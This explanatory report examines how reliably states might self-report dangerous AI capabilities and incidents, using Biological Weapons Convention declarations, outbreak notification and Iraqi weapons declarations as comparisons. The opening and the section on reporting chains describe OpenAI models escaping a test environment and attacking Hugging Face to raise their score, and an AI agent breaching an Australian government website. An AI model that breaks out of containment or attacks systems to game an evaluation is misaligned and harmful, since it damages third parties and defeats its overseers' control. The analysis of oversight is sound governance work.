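# How reliable state self-reporting of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents could be

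## What it means for a state to report on itself

State self-reporting means a government tells other governments, or an international body, about its own activities or mishaps. Treaties on weapons, disease, nuclear accidents and ozone-depleting gases depend on it, because a government can usually see more of what happens on its territory than outsiders can. Governments are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and several proposals would have states declare the dangerous abilities of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

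A case from July 2026 shows what such a report might have to cover. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how some of OpenAI's models, while being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws, broke out of the test environment and reached the open internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get material that would raise their score. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Both companies are American, and the immediate damage was limited. If the target had been a foreign hospital, or if a test had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, would the developer's government have told other governments, how soon, and would its account have been true?

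### Declarations, notifications, capabilities and incidents

A declaration is a scheduled report on what a state has or does, such as the forms that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit each year. A notification is a prompt report that a particular event has happened. For example, the International Health Regulations require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a serious outbreak. Outsiders can tell when a declaration is late because it has a due date, but they can't tell that a notification is missing unless they already know of the event.

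How reliable a state's reports are also depends on what it reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, so it has a date and often a victim who may complain. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks, weapons development or acting outside human control. It has no victim or obvious date, and a developer may find it weeks after training ends or miss it because nobody ran the right test.

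Capabilities therefore mostly suit declarations, and incidents mostly suit notifications. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through a set of rules for deciding which events need an international response. They describe cases where a developer sees a model give help with a chemical or biological weapon, or learns that someone has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see whether harm follows because it would happen outside the developer's systems. The reporting rules of the European Union and California mostly require a report only after harm occurs. The paper proposes an alternative modelled on the outbreak rules, under which any case of smallpox requires a notification however few people are ill. Under that approach, some discoveries about what a model can do would need a prompt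 notification instead of waiting for the next declaration.

### Five measures of a reporting system

The participation rate is the share of states bound or asked to report that do so in a given year. Anyone with a list of members and a list of submissions can calculate it, which is probably why people quote it most. It doesn't show whether the reports are true, because a false "nothing to declare" counts as much as a candid answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states owe a declaration, 95 file one, and five have a dangerous program to declare. If all five file but four leave the program out, participation is 95% and readers learn of only one of the five programs.

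Timeliness is the time between an event or deadline and the report, and a figure for it is hard to interpret unless both points are stated. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* gives the dates for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread to 29 countries in 2003. China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002, 87 days before the report. Under the present rules, most countries have agreed to report within 24 hours. Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* that this period starts when the state determines that a reportable event exists, so a state that took 86 days to make that determination and reported the next morning would still meet the deadline.

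A report is complete if it contains everything it should, and accurate if what it contains is true. A declaration can be accurate in every line and still omit a laboratory. An inaccurate report can overstate as well as understate. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, raised the suspicion of "commercial hype" in American companies' disclosures, and quoted a computer scientist at Imperial College London saying that OpenAI's warning about its model's cyber skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". A developer, or a government proud of its developers, may have reason to exaggerate a capability. A foreign government may also discount a true report as marketing.

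The remaining measure is whether recipients read the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether officials have, since 2024, published records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents, and on whether officials have responded to incidents in public databases. Those are better tests than whether a reporting channel exists, which the same assessment also counts. *Transparency for governance*, a study of transparency policies, explains that disclosure works when recipients' responses change the discloser's incentives, and recipients can't respond to a report they haven't read.

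### Why a report goes missing

A state may fail to report because it does not know of the event or capability, because it knows but cannot compile a report, or because it chooses not to report.

A state may fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed it on 10 September. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an inquiry was to examine how the country's security agencies had failed to detect the breach themselves. Even after a state learns of an incident, it may need time to establish what happened. A minister said the government felt sure of what the agent had done only after a technical briefing from the company on 22 September. If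 Australia had been required to give other states a full account within a day, it could not have done so.

Evidence that states deliberately withhold or delay reports comes mainly from public health. *Concealing Disease* examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, led to delay. Talwar and colleagues describe interview and survey studies in which the national officials responsible for reporting to WHO blamed poor surveillance, but also fear of damage to tourism and trade.

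All three causes look the same from outside, because each results in no report. But they need different remedies. Money for laboratories will not persuade a government that prefers silence to report, and a penalty cannot make a government report what it has no means of knowing. The causes can also overlap, because a state can choose not to look. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) treats looking for outbreaks and reporting them as linked decisions. A government that expects to lose by reporting has little reason to pay for detection. The equivalent in AI would be a government that never asks developers for their test results and can then truthfully deny knowing of any dangerous model.

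### When reporting pays

A simple model captures the choice of a state that does know. Let C be the cost of reporting, such as lost trade or embarrassment, and R the reward, such as outside help. Let d be the chance that others find out anyway, and P the added penalty for having hidden the matter. Reporting leaves the state with R − C. Silence leaves it with an expected loss of dP. The state reports if R − C is greater than −dP, which rearranges to:

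R + dP > C

Take C = 10, R = 2 and P = 20, in any common unit. The condition is then 2 + 20d > 10, so the state reports only if d exceeds 0.4. Other values, equally invented, move the threshold:

| C | R | P | The state reports if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | d exceeds 0.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | d exceeds 0.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | d exceeds 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | d exceeds 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | never, even if discovery is certain |

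Cutting the cost of reporting by 4 has the same effect as raising the reward by 4. The effect of the penalty depends on d, the probability of discovery, so even a severe penalty has little effect when discovery is unlikely.

The rule counts only P as the loss to a state caught hiding an outbreak, but trading partners may also close their borders once the outbreak is public, whoever made it public. The state then avoids C only if the outbreak stays secret, so the condition becomes R + dP > (1 − d)C. With the original numbers, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.27. Laxminarayan and Malani also consider "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an outbreak, without waiting for a confirmed report. A state that will suffer these sanctions anyway has less to gain by keeping quiet.

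SARS shows how large C, the cost of candor, can be. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* records that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests and that the disease cost the world economy an estimated US$40 billion. The disease would have caused some of that loss even if no one had reported it, so these figures are an upper bound on C.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), a study of meningitis in 54 African countries, is the best test of the model's terms. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would bring closer scrutiny of their own pilgrims, which raised C. Each year a further 5.0% of the countries stopped reporting any cases, relative to the earlier trend. From 1996 an international group supplied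 subsidized vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, which raised R, and the share of countries reporting then grew by 6.2% a year. The drop after 1988 was much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. Nobody would have believed these countries if they had claimed to have no cases, so their d was already high.

These results are only suggestive. The study notes that observational data cannot prove cause, and WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine supply, which may explain part of the rise. With measles reports as a comparison, the effect of the reward remained, at 6.6% a year, but the effect of the Hajj rule shrank to 3.4% and became statistically weak. The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that negative consequences deter it.

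The chance of discovery depends on people outside the government. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a 2012 paper, found that unofficial reports had prompted most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations. Discovery does not always lead to a penalty. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states often know of other countries' violations but keep quiet because speaking up would expose their intelligence sources or commercial secrets. So d must be the chance that others both discover an incident and are willing to act on it. If rivals would detect a hidden AI incident 60% of the time but act in only half of those cases, d is 0.3, and the state in the worked example stays silent.

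### The chain from developer to foreign government

A government can usually make this choice about AI only after a company has decided whether to report to it. The developer must notice the incident or capability and tell its government, which must then tell other governments. Suppose the developer notices 80% of incidents and tells its government about 70% of those, and the government passes on 60% of what it hears. Other governments then learn of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, of all incidents. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows that official honesty has a limited effect, because even if the government passed on everything it heard, other governments would learn of only 56% of incidents.

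Reporting through this chain also takes time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the Australian case through documents tabled in parliament. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency's inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email. The news took about 92 days to reach the top of government, 83 of them before OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency directly, whereas a warning from government to government would have needed at least one more decision.

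The developer's choice follows the same inequality as the state's, and P is now often close to zero. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no US federal law clearly requires companies to disclose such break-outs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. India has tried to lower C instead, with guidelines for a national AI incident database in which a report carries no threat of penalty. There is a precedent in US aviation, where reporting systems give limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

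### Biology and health as comparisons

Biology resembles AI in that harmless and dangerous work can look identical from outside. The same laboratory equipment serves vaccine and weapons research, and the same AI system may help repair software or attack it. Public health also has a long record of states being harmed by giving warnings that mostly benefit others. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the basic bargain to a series of conferences that began in 1851: states give notice of disease, and other states limit measures that would harm the reporting states' trade. In the terms of the model, the recipients agree to keep C low.

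Self-reporting could be less reliable for AI because private developers hold most of the facts. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while" inside the company. A government has no routine way to learn of such events unless the developer reports them or a victim complains. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) says that most reporting now comes from voluntary initiatives, and suggests that governments support independent incident databases to cross-check what industry submits.

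AI capabilities also change within months. A high-containment laboratory will normally still be in the same building when the next annual declaration is due, but a developer can replace a model, or give an old one new tools, several times in that period. A declaration that was complete and accurate when a government signed it may therefore omit the most dangerous model in use by the time it is read.

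## Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Instead, members send each other a set of forms every year about their laboratories, defense research and vaccine plants. Diplomats call these forms confidence-building measures (CBMs) and a completed set a return. The first exchange was in 1987, so there are almost four decades of evidence on how governments respond when asked to declare sensitive work that nobody will check.

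### What the forms ask

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) traces the forms to a conference in 1986, where members agreed to share information on four subjects to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 states drew up the first forms the next year. In 1991 members added questions on defense programs, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine production. In 2011 they deleted Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, and made minor changes to some others. Six forms remain:

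| Form | What a state reports |
|---|---|
| A | Part 1: research centers and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment. Part 2: biological defense research programs |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish and use their results |
| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programs, back to 1946 |
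| G | Facilities that produce vaccines |

A state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for any form on a cover sheet, and a sheet with only ticks still counts as a return.

Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. They go to the Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's four-person secretariat in Geneva, which accepts late ones at any time. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late return is much better than none. Even a return filed on the deadline would reveal a laboratory project begun on 1 January 2024 only after 470 days, and one begun on 31 December 2024 after 105 days.

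### The dispute over "politically binding"

Members disagree about whether they have to file declarations. Under the 1986 agreement, they "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", and diplomats described the commitment as "politically binding". Feakes (2023), who heads the convention's support unit, writes in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* that later conferences "urged and called upon" members to file.

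Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 people who work on the Convention and found substantial support for both readings, including among national delegations. Some argued that the CBMs have the same standing as other review conference decisions, such as the one to collect annual financial contributions, because members adopted them by consensus. Others regarded filing as voluntary because the treaty does not mention CBMs and there is no legal duty to file. The dispute continued in August 2025, when several delegations proposed to settle it by making returns mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees would accept a legal duty only as part of a wider package that includes verification.

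The word "declaration" is also disputed. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript, records Feakes telling members that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". In arms control, the word often means a legally binding statement that others use to judge compliance. A CBM return is a declaration only in the looser sense of a scheduled report.

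Anyone with access to the list can see that a return is missing, so in the condition R + dP > C, the chance of discovery, d, is 1. But the penalty, P, is close to zero, so a state files if it thinks the benefit is worth the effort. The record of who files mostly reflects that judgment.

### How many states file, and when

Fewer than half of the members filed in every year until 2021. The shares have since been higher:

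| Year of filing | Returns | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 | 183 | 50% |
| 2023 | 104 or 106 | 185 | 56% or 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 187 | 60% |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 | 189 | 57% |

Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023, excluding second copies from four states that filed in two languages or in both a public and a restricted version. Richard Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) gives 106. Late returns could explain the difference. BWPP (2023) reported that the support unit announced the hundredth return of 2023 only on 30 November, more than seven months after the deadline. The 2025 figure is a partial count because of late returns, and the unit expected a new record by the end of the year.

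Sources also differ on the number of members. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives 189, which matches its statement that Comoros was the 188th to join and Kiribati was next. Using one figure instead of the other changes the 2025 rate by less than half a percentage point.

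The date of the count makes a much larger difference. The number of states that met the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025, but those 67 were only about 35% of members. By mid-August, 54% had filed. Reports of participation rates for annual declarations should include the date of the count.

According to the United Nations transcript, 63 states filed every year from 2020 to 2025. Another 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. The remaining 91 have filed at least once, but not every year since 2020. When a state skips a year, readers cannot tell whether anything changed.

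The rate also gives every state equal weight. The support unit's list for 2017 to 2021 shows returns every year from China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Russia, and none from many small states, such as Barbados, Nauru and Niue. Most of the absent states probably have little to declare, but the list also shows no returns from North Korea or Indonesia. Israel has not signed the Convention, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it, so the rate excludes both. A participation rate of 60% could therefore mean that the returns cover nearly all of the relevant laboratories, or that they omit the few of greatest concern.

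### Why states do not file

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Shearer and colleagues, who held 37 interviews between May 2023 and January 2024 with 38 people from national delegations and 15 independent experts. They sorted the responses into 73 themes and counted how often each came up.

Apart from the dispute over obligation, the main complaint was the effort that declarations take. The relevant laboratories and programs are spread over several ministries, universities and companies, and an official who has never filed may not know which ones count. The first declaration takes far more work than later ones, because many states update the previous year's text. Interviewees also described reporting fatigue. The same few officials may have to complete the Convention's forms, a UN Security Council questionnaire on weapons of mass destruction and the yearly self-assessment under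 the International Health Regulations, all of which overlap.

Other figures support the complaint. At a workshop in Geneva in late 2024, the support unit polled national contact points, the officials who prepare the returns. A third of those who answered spent more than two weeks on a return. Almost half needed guidance or significant help, and 42% had been doing the work for only one or two years. Many countries have also told the unit that their contact point has no legal power to make other ministries hand over information.

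The effort of filing deters states more when they see little value in the result. Interviewees described a cycle in which low participation makes the collection less useful and filing harder to justify. But some delegations found compiling their own return useful because it showed them which agencies did what and where their laws had gaps. Poorer countries valued the chance to find partners and aid. The filing state gets these benefits even if nobody else reads its return.

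Most accounts of why states do not file come from states that do, and more interviews of the same kind would not fix this. Shearer and colleagues invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and people from 24 countries took part. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly, three with new filers and only two with states that rarely or never file. The support unit has also learned little from states that do not file about their reasons. At the 2025 meeting, for example, Bhutan, which filed every year from 2017 to 2021, argued that the main obstacle was a lack of resources and not of political will, and other delegations agreed. Bhutan knows how hard the work is for a small state, but its own record shows that a small state can do it.

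### What raised participation

The support unit attributes the recent rise largely to its own outreach, and also to greater interest among members. Since 2022 it has run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 member states. It relaunched its electronic filing platform in March 2024. Members have also encouraged newcomers to begin with a partial submission.

The timing gives the training claim some support. Annual returns stayed between 78 and 92 from 2017 to 2021, a rise of at most 14 in four years, and then rose by 21 in the next three. The number of first-time filers is stronger evidence, because the unit aims its help at states that have never filed or file irregularly. There was one first-time filer in 2020 and nine in the first seven and a half months of 2025.

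However, returns had already reached record levels in 2020 and 2021. The unit held some online sessions in those years, which may have contributed, but the larger program came afterwards. Members also held a review conference in 2022 and set up a working group that has discussed CBMs since 2023. The previous review conference, in 2016, coincided with a small peak in returns, followed by a dip the next year. The unit trains states that ask for help or show an interest, and these are the most likely to have filed anyway. Comparing states that received training early with similar states still waiting for it would test the training's effect much better than the annual totals do.

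The platform's effect is even harder to judge. States sent 21 of the 92 returns in 2021 through an earlier version of it, and 30 of the 102 returns that had arrived by mid-August 2025 through the present one. Returns by email or post hardly changed, from 71 to 72. The platform could account for nearly all of the growth, but the totals would look the same if states that used to email their returns had switched to the platform while newcomers filed by email.

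Accepting partial returns cannot explain much of the rise in participation by itself, because the idea came earlier. Members agreed in 2012 and 2013 to consider a step-by-step approach, under which a "less than perfect" first return would have no negative consequences, but by 2016 participation had risen only slightly. Japan has promoted the approach since then, and it may work better combined with training. The participation rate counts a state that sends only Form E, a list of its laws, the same as one that describes every high-containment laboratory, so participation can rise while the average return becomes less complete.

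Some states evidently hadn't filed declarations because they were unable to, or at least because of a reluctance that a little help could overcome. At least 27 states have filed for the first time since 2020, without any new penalty for not filing. This progress depends on donors, because voluntary contributions pay for most of the outreach, and Feakes warned members that it could reverse if the money stopped.

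### Whether anyone checks or reads the returns

Numerous interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that they worried about false or missing information, deliberate or not. Several said that without a legal duty, states share only what they want to. Interviewees also thought a state unlikely to reveal anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. Innocent errors are also common, because states differ over what counts as biological defense, translations of key terms vary, and small offices lack the staff to check their figures.

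No one is responsible for telling these cases apart. The support unit has no mandate to analyze the contents of returns. It can count them, but states use the "nothing new to declare" box in different ways, which complicates the count. There is no formal procedure for asking a state to explain a discrepancy, so suspicious omissions and clerical mistakes both stay in the record.

An honest and careful return would also leave a lot out. The forms are largely unchanged since 1991. They concentrate on laboratories with the highest containment, but interviewees pointed out that much work on dangerous organisms is done at lower levels. The forms also miss many universities and companies that now have the relevant skills. Floor space and staff numbers are less informative than they once were, because modern methods let a small team do what used to require a large plant. Meanwhile, anyone can find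 scientific papers and many outbreak reports online long before the return arrives. Interviewees wanted better questions but warned that longer forms could discourage states from taking part.

Until 2006, the returns were hard to read. The UN printed them as a single volume, typically more than 1,000 pages long, with each return in whichever of six languages the state had used. Users can search and translate the returns on the present platform, but it still has few users. By August 2025 it had about 440 registered users from 126 member states, so a third of member states had no one who could log in.

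In the 2024 workshop poll, 7% of contact points said they looked at other states' returns regularly, 34% sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. About 60 of the roughly 90 participants took part, so about four people were regular readers. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Officials who attend a workshop on CBMs are probably keener than other contact points, so the true figure is probably lower. But a contact point's job is to write the return, and intelligence or defense analysts in the same government may read returns that the contact point does not. In the same poll, 77% saw value in members discussing the returns together.

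States made public 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 (30%) and about 35% of the returns that had arrived by August 2025. Only other member states can read the rest. This restriction matters because independent researchers have the time and local knowledge to notice when a laboratory is missing from a return, and few governments have shown that they check for this.

Shearer and colleagues conclude that CBMs have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, but their interviewees generally thought that the forms contribute to their purpose, despite major barriers. Both are opinions about usefulness. Testing the forms' accuracy requires a case in which outsiders later learned what a state was really doing.

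### The Soviet returns and the Russian admission

The Soviet Union provides that case. Russia told members in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987, and that it volunteers more information than the forms require. The Soviet Union made the declarations for the first five of those years.

During those years the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons program ever known. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization whose institutes developed diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox for military use. The 1987 forms covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, but had no direct question about weapons. A government could therefore submit an accurate but incomplete return by naming an institute, giving its address and describing only its peaceful research.

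Form B would have covered the most notorious event of the program if it had existed at the time. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and were still doing so in 1986, when members agreed to exchange information on unusual outbreaks. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that military work had been the cause. An investigation led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, published in 1994, showed that most victims had been downwind of a military laboratory.

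Foreign governments learned the scale and purpose of the Soviet program from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. The annual declarations had listed where some of the scientists worked but had not explained what the work was for.

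Russia made the admission on Form F, which members had added in 1991. Its 1992 return declared an offensive program that had run from 1946 to March 1992. By Russia's own account, the program had continued for 17 years after the Convention came into force, so every Soviet return had come from a state that was violating it. The form probably deserves only part of the credit for the admission. Defectors had already revealed much of the program, the United States and Britain were pressing for an explanation, and the new government could blame the old one. In the model's terms, the program had largely been discovered, and Russia had less to lose by admitting it. But the form gave Russia a place to put the admission on record, and it gave other states a text to check against what they knew.

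Whether the Soviet Union stockpiled biological weapons remains in dispute. Russia's Form F denied it, but Alibek described the production of agents by the ton. The United States and Britain regarded Russia's declaration as incomplete. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visits, and experts went to non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them, and the arrangement lapsed. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had the power to check biological declarations on site.

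The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's declarations do not show whether it destroyed the old program or turned it to peaceful use. Since 2021 the department has also assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program. Russia denies this and accuses the United States of military biological work in other countries, including Ukraine, which the United States denies. In 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian request for an investigation.

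That quarrel now extends to the forms. Russia wants a new one on military biological activities that a state carries out abroad, and argues that members currently disclose nothing about such work. Several people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific aid. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously given who was making it and why. A state with other motives can still point out a real gap in the forms, but members have no neutral body to judge such proposals on their merits.

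### The failed protocol and the present talks

Members began an earlier attempt to add checks in 1994, when they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, partly out of the same concern about what states could hide in unverified returns. The draft that the group's chair circulated in 2001 would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities. International staff would have visited some of these facilities, and members could have requested an investigation if they suspected a breach.

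The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not reliably detect violations, because a country can hide a weapons program in ordinary-looking facilities, and that visits would expose commercial secrets and defense research. Supporters thought visits would be worthwhile even if they might miss a violation, because they would make hiding one riskier and more expensive. Negotiations stopped, and the review conference that opened later that year ended in 2002 without a final declaration.

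Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when members created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group decides by consensus, so one objection can block a text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, while the large majority broadly supported the draft report. The United States has also had reservations. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification concentrate on the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy them, while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

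The annual meetings, where members might have discussed the returns, have stalled. Russia has objected each year to the terms on which observers attend. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but ended on the first, after members failed to agree on rules of procedure or a program of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Members have not properly discussed the support unit's annual report, which contains the participation figures, at these meetings since the 2022 review conference, according to CBW Events (2025).

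The working group has made more progress. Its 2025 draft proposed regular training, support for partial first returns, a better platform and a process for reviewing the forms. It also proposed that the support unit compile factual information about the returns. Switzerland wanted the unit to show trends in the returns' contents as well as count them. Iran insisted that the unit not use open sources, which would prevent it from comparing a state's return with public information about that state. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that, by the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed the whole section on CBMs and provisionally agreed 93.5% of the full text, including text settled only in informal talks. None of the text is binding unless delegations adopt the whole report.

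UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the group's last scheduled session for 7 to 11 December 2026, after which the group's report goes to a review conference in 2027. Delegations already accept that this conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they have not agreed what that group could propose. The chair has asked members to find ways to put some decisions into effect in 2027, warning that these might otherwise have to wait for the following review conference in 2032.

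## Weapons declarations that inspectors checked: Iraq and Syria

Nobody had the power to check the Soviet Union's biological weapons declarations, and defectors did much to expose them as false. Iraq after 1991 and Syria after 2013 also made false declarations, but international inspectors could visit sites, take samples and ask for records in both countries. Inspectors needed about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons agents. In Syria, they were still finding undeclared chemical weapons in 2026, more than 12 years after the first declaration.

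### Iraq's denial and the imported growth medium

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and required Iraq to declare its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the declarations on biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its teams could enter any site without notice, demand documents and fly over the country. Few states have made declarations under as much coercion as Iraq, which could not freely export oil until it complied and had American and British forces stationed in the region.

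The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that Iraq nevertheless denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons program. In August 1991 Iraq admitted to some research, which it called defensive. It described Al Hakam, its main production plant, as an animal feed factory. Inspectors who went there saw equipment that could have been used for either animal feed or biological weapons, so the visit could not establish what workers had made there before.

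In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and friendly governments, and tried to draw up a material balance. To do this, inspectors add up how much of a material a country acquired, subtract what it still has and what it can show it used, and ask about the rest. The method works for any program that depends on large purchases from abroad, as AI programs depend on specialized chips. UNSCOM applied it to growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant needs tons.

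According to the Middle East Policy Council, the breakthrough came when UNSCOM discovered that an import division of the ministry in charge of military industry had bought the medium. Iraq said it was for hospitals. The inspectors' calculation went roughly as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medium that Iraq had imported | 39 tonnes |
| Medium that inspectors found unused | 22 tonnes |
| Medium without an explanation | 17 tonnes |
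| Use by all Iraqi hospitals | less than 0.2 tonnes a year |

At 0.2 tonnes a year, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use up the imports, but the medium keeps for only a few years. The missing 17 tonnes alone was 85 years' supply. The packaging didn't suit hospital use either, since the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg and diagnostic laboratories buy it in small jars because it spoils after opening. Iraq said that the missing medium had gone to provincial hospitals and that rioters destroyed it there in 1991.

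The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives total imports before 1991 as 42 tonnes, which would make the gap 20 tonnes. Hospital use does not explain the gap on either figure. However, UNSCOM could not determine from the calculation which organisms Iraq had grown, whether it had put them into weapons, or whether any remained.

### The admissions of 1995 and the defector

The accounts were only as accurate as the import figures, which Iraq did not want to supply. The United Nations (2003) says former suppliers provided information about Iraq's purchases of equipment and growth medium. In May and June 1995, UNSCOM asked Iraq to explain this evidence. UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that Iraq had offered to settle the biological questions if the commission first agreed that all other areas were closed. Iraq was in effect asking for a larger reward before it would report.

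On 1 July 1995, just over four years after its first denial and less than a year after the review, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. It still denied putting them into weapons. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that month that Iraq had given information on where the 17 tonnes were.

Iraq admitted producing biological agents more than five weeks before Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The accounting had therefore already led Iraq to abandon its denial, although people often credit his departure with the program's discovery. His departure did expose much of what the accounting had missed. Iraq expected him to talk, so it blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a farm where they found crates of documents. UNSCOM (1999) divides its record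 into the periods before and after he left. According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, UNSCOM could report by October that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them before the 1991 war.

Iraq now declared about 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 liters of anthrax. UNSCOM's experts thought Iraq had made two to four times as much of most agents. They could not settle this, because Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991 and could show few records of doing so. In January 1999, after more than seven years of inspections, UNSCOM concluded that it could not present a biological material balance, which compares the agent produced with the agent used, destroyed or remaining, because it had no firm basis for either side. It knew that Iraq had lied, but could not establish how much agent Iraq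 had produced or whether all of it was gone.

### How gaps in the accounts became weapons in 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and for four years the open questions could only be studied on paper. When inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, the new UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, began with two lists of unresolved issues from 1999. According to a summary by the Commonwealth Institute, the items still unaccounted for included about 650 filled munitions, 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX and 2,160 kg of growth medium. The growth medium was about 5% of the 42 tonnes Iraq had imported.

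Each item on such a list is something whose fate inspectors could not confirm, but the US government treated the lists as evidence of hidden weapons. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published in October 2002, stated as fact that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". It also cited the revelations after the 1991 war as proof of how hard Iraq had worked to withhold information. The argument was partly reasonable, because Iraq had lied about its weapons for years. But Kamal, whose defection American officials cited as proof of Iraqi deceit, had also told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

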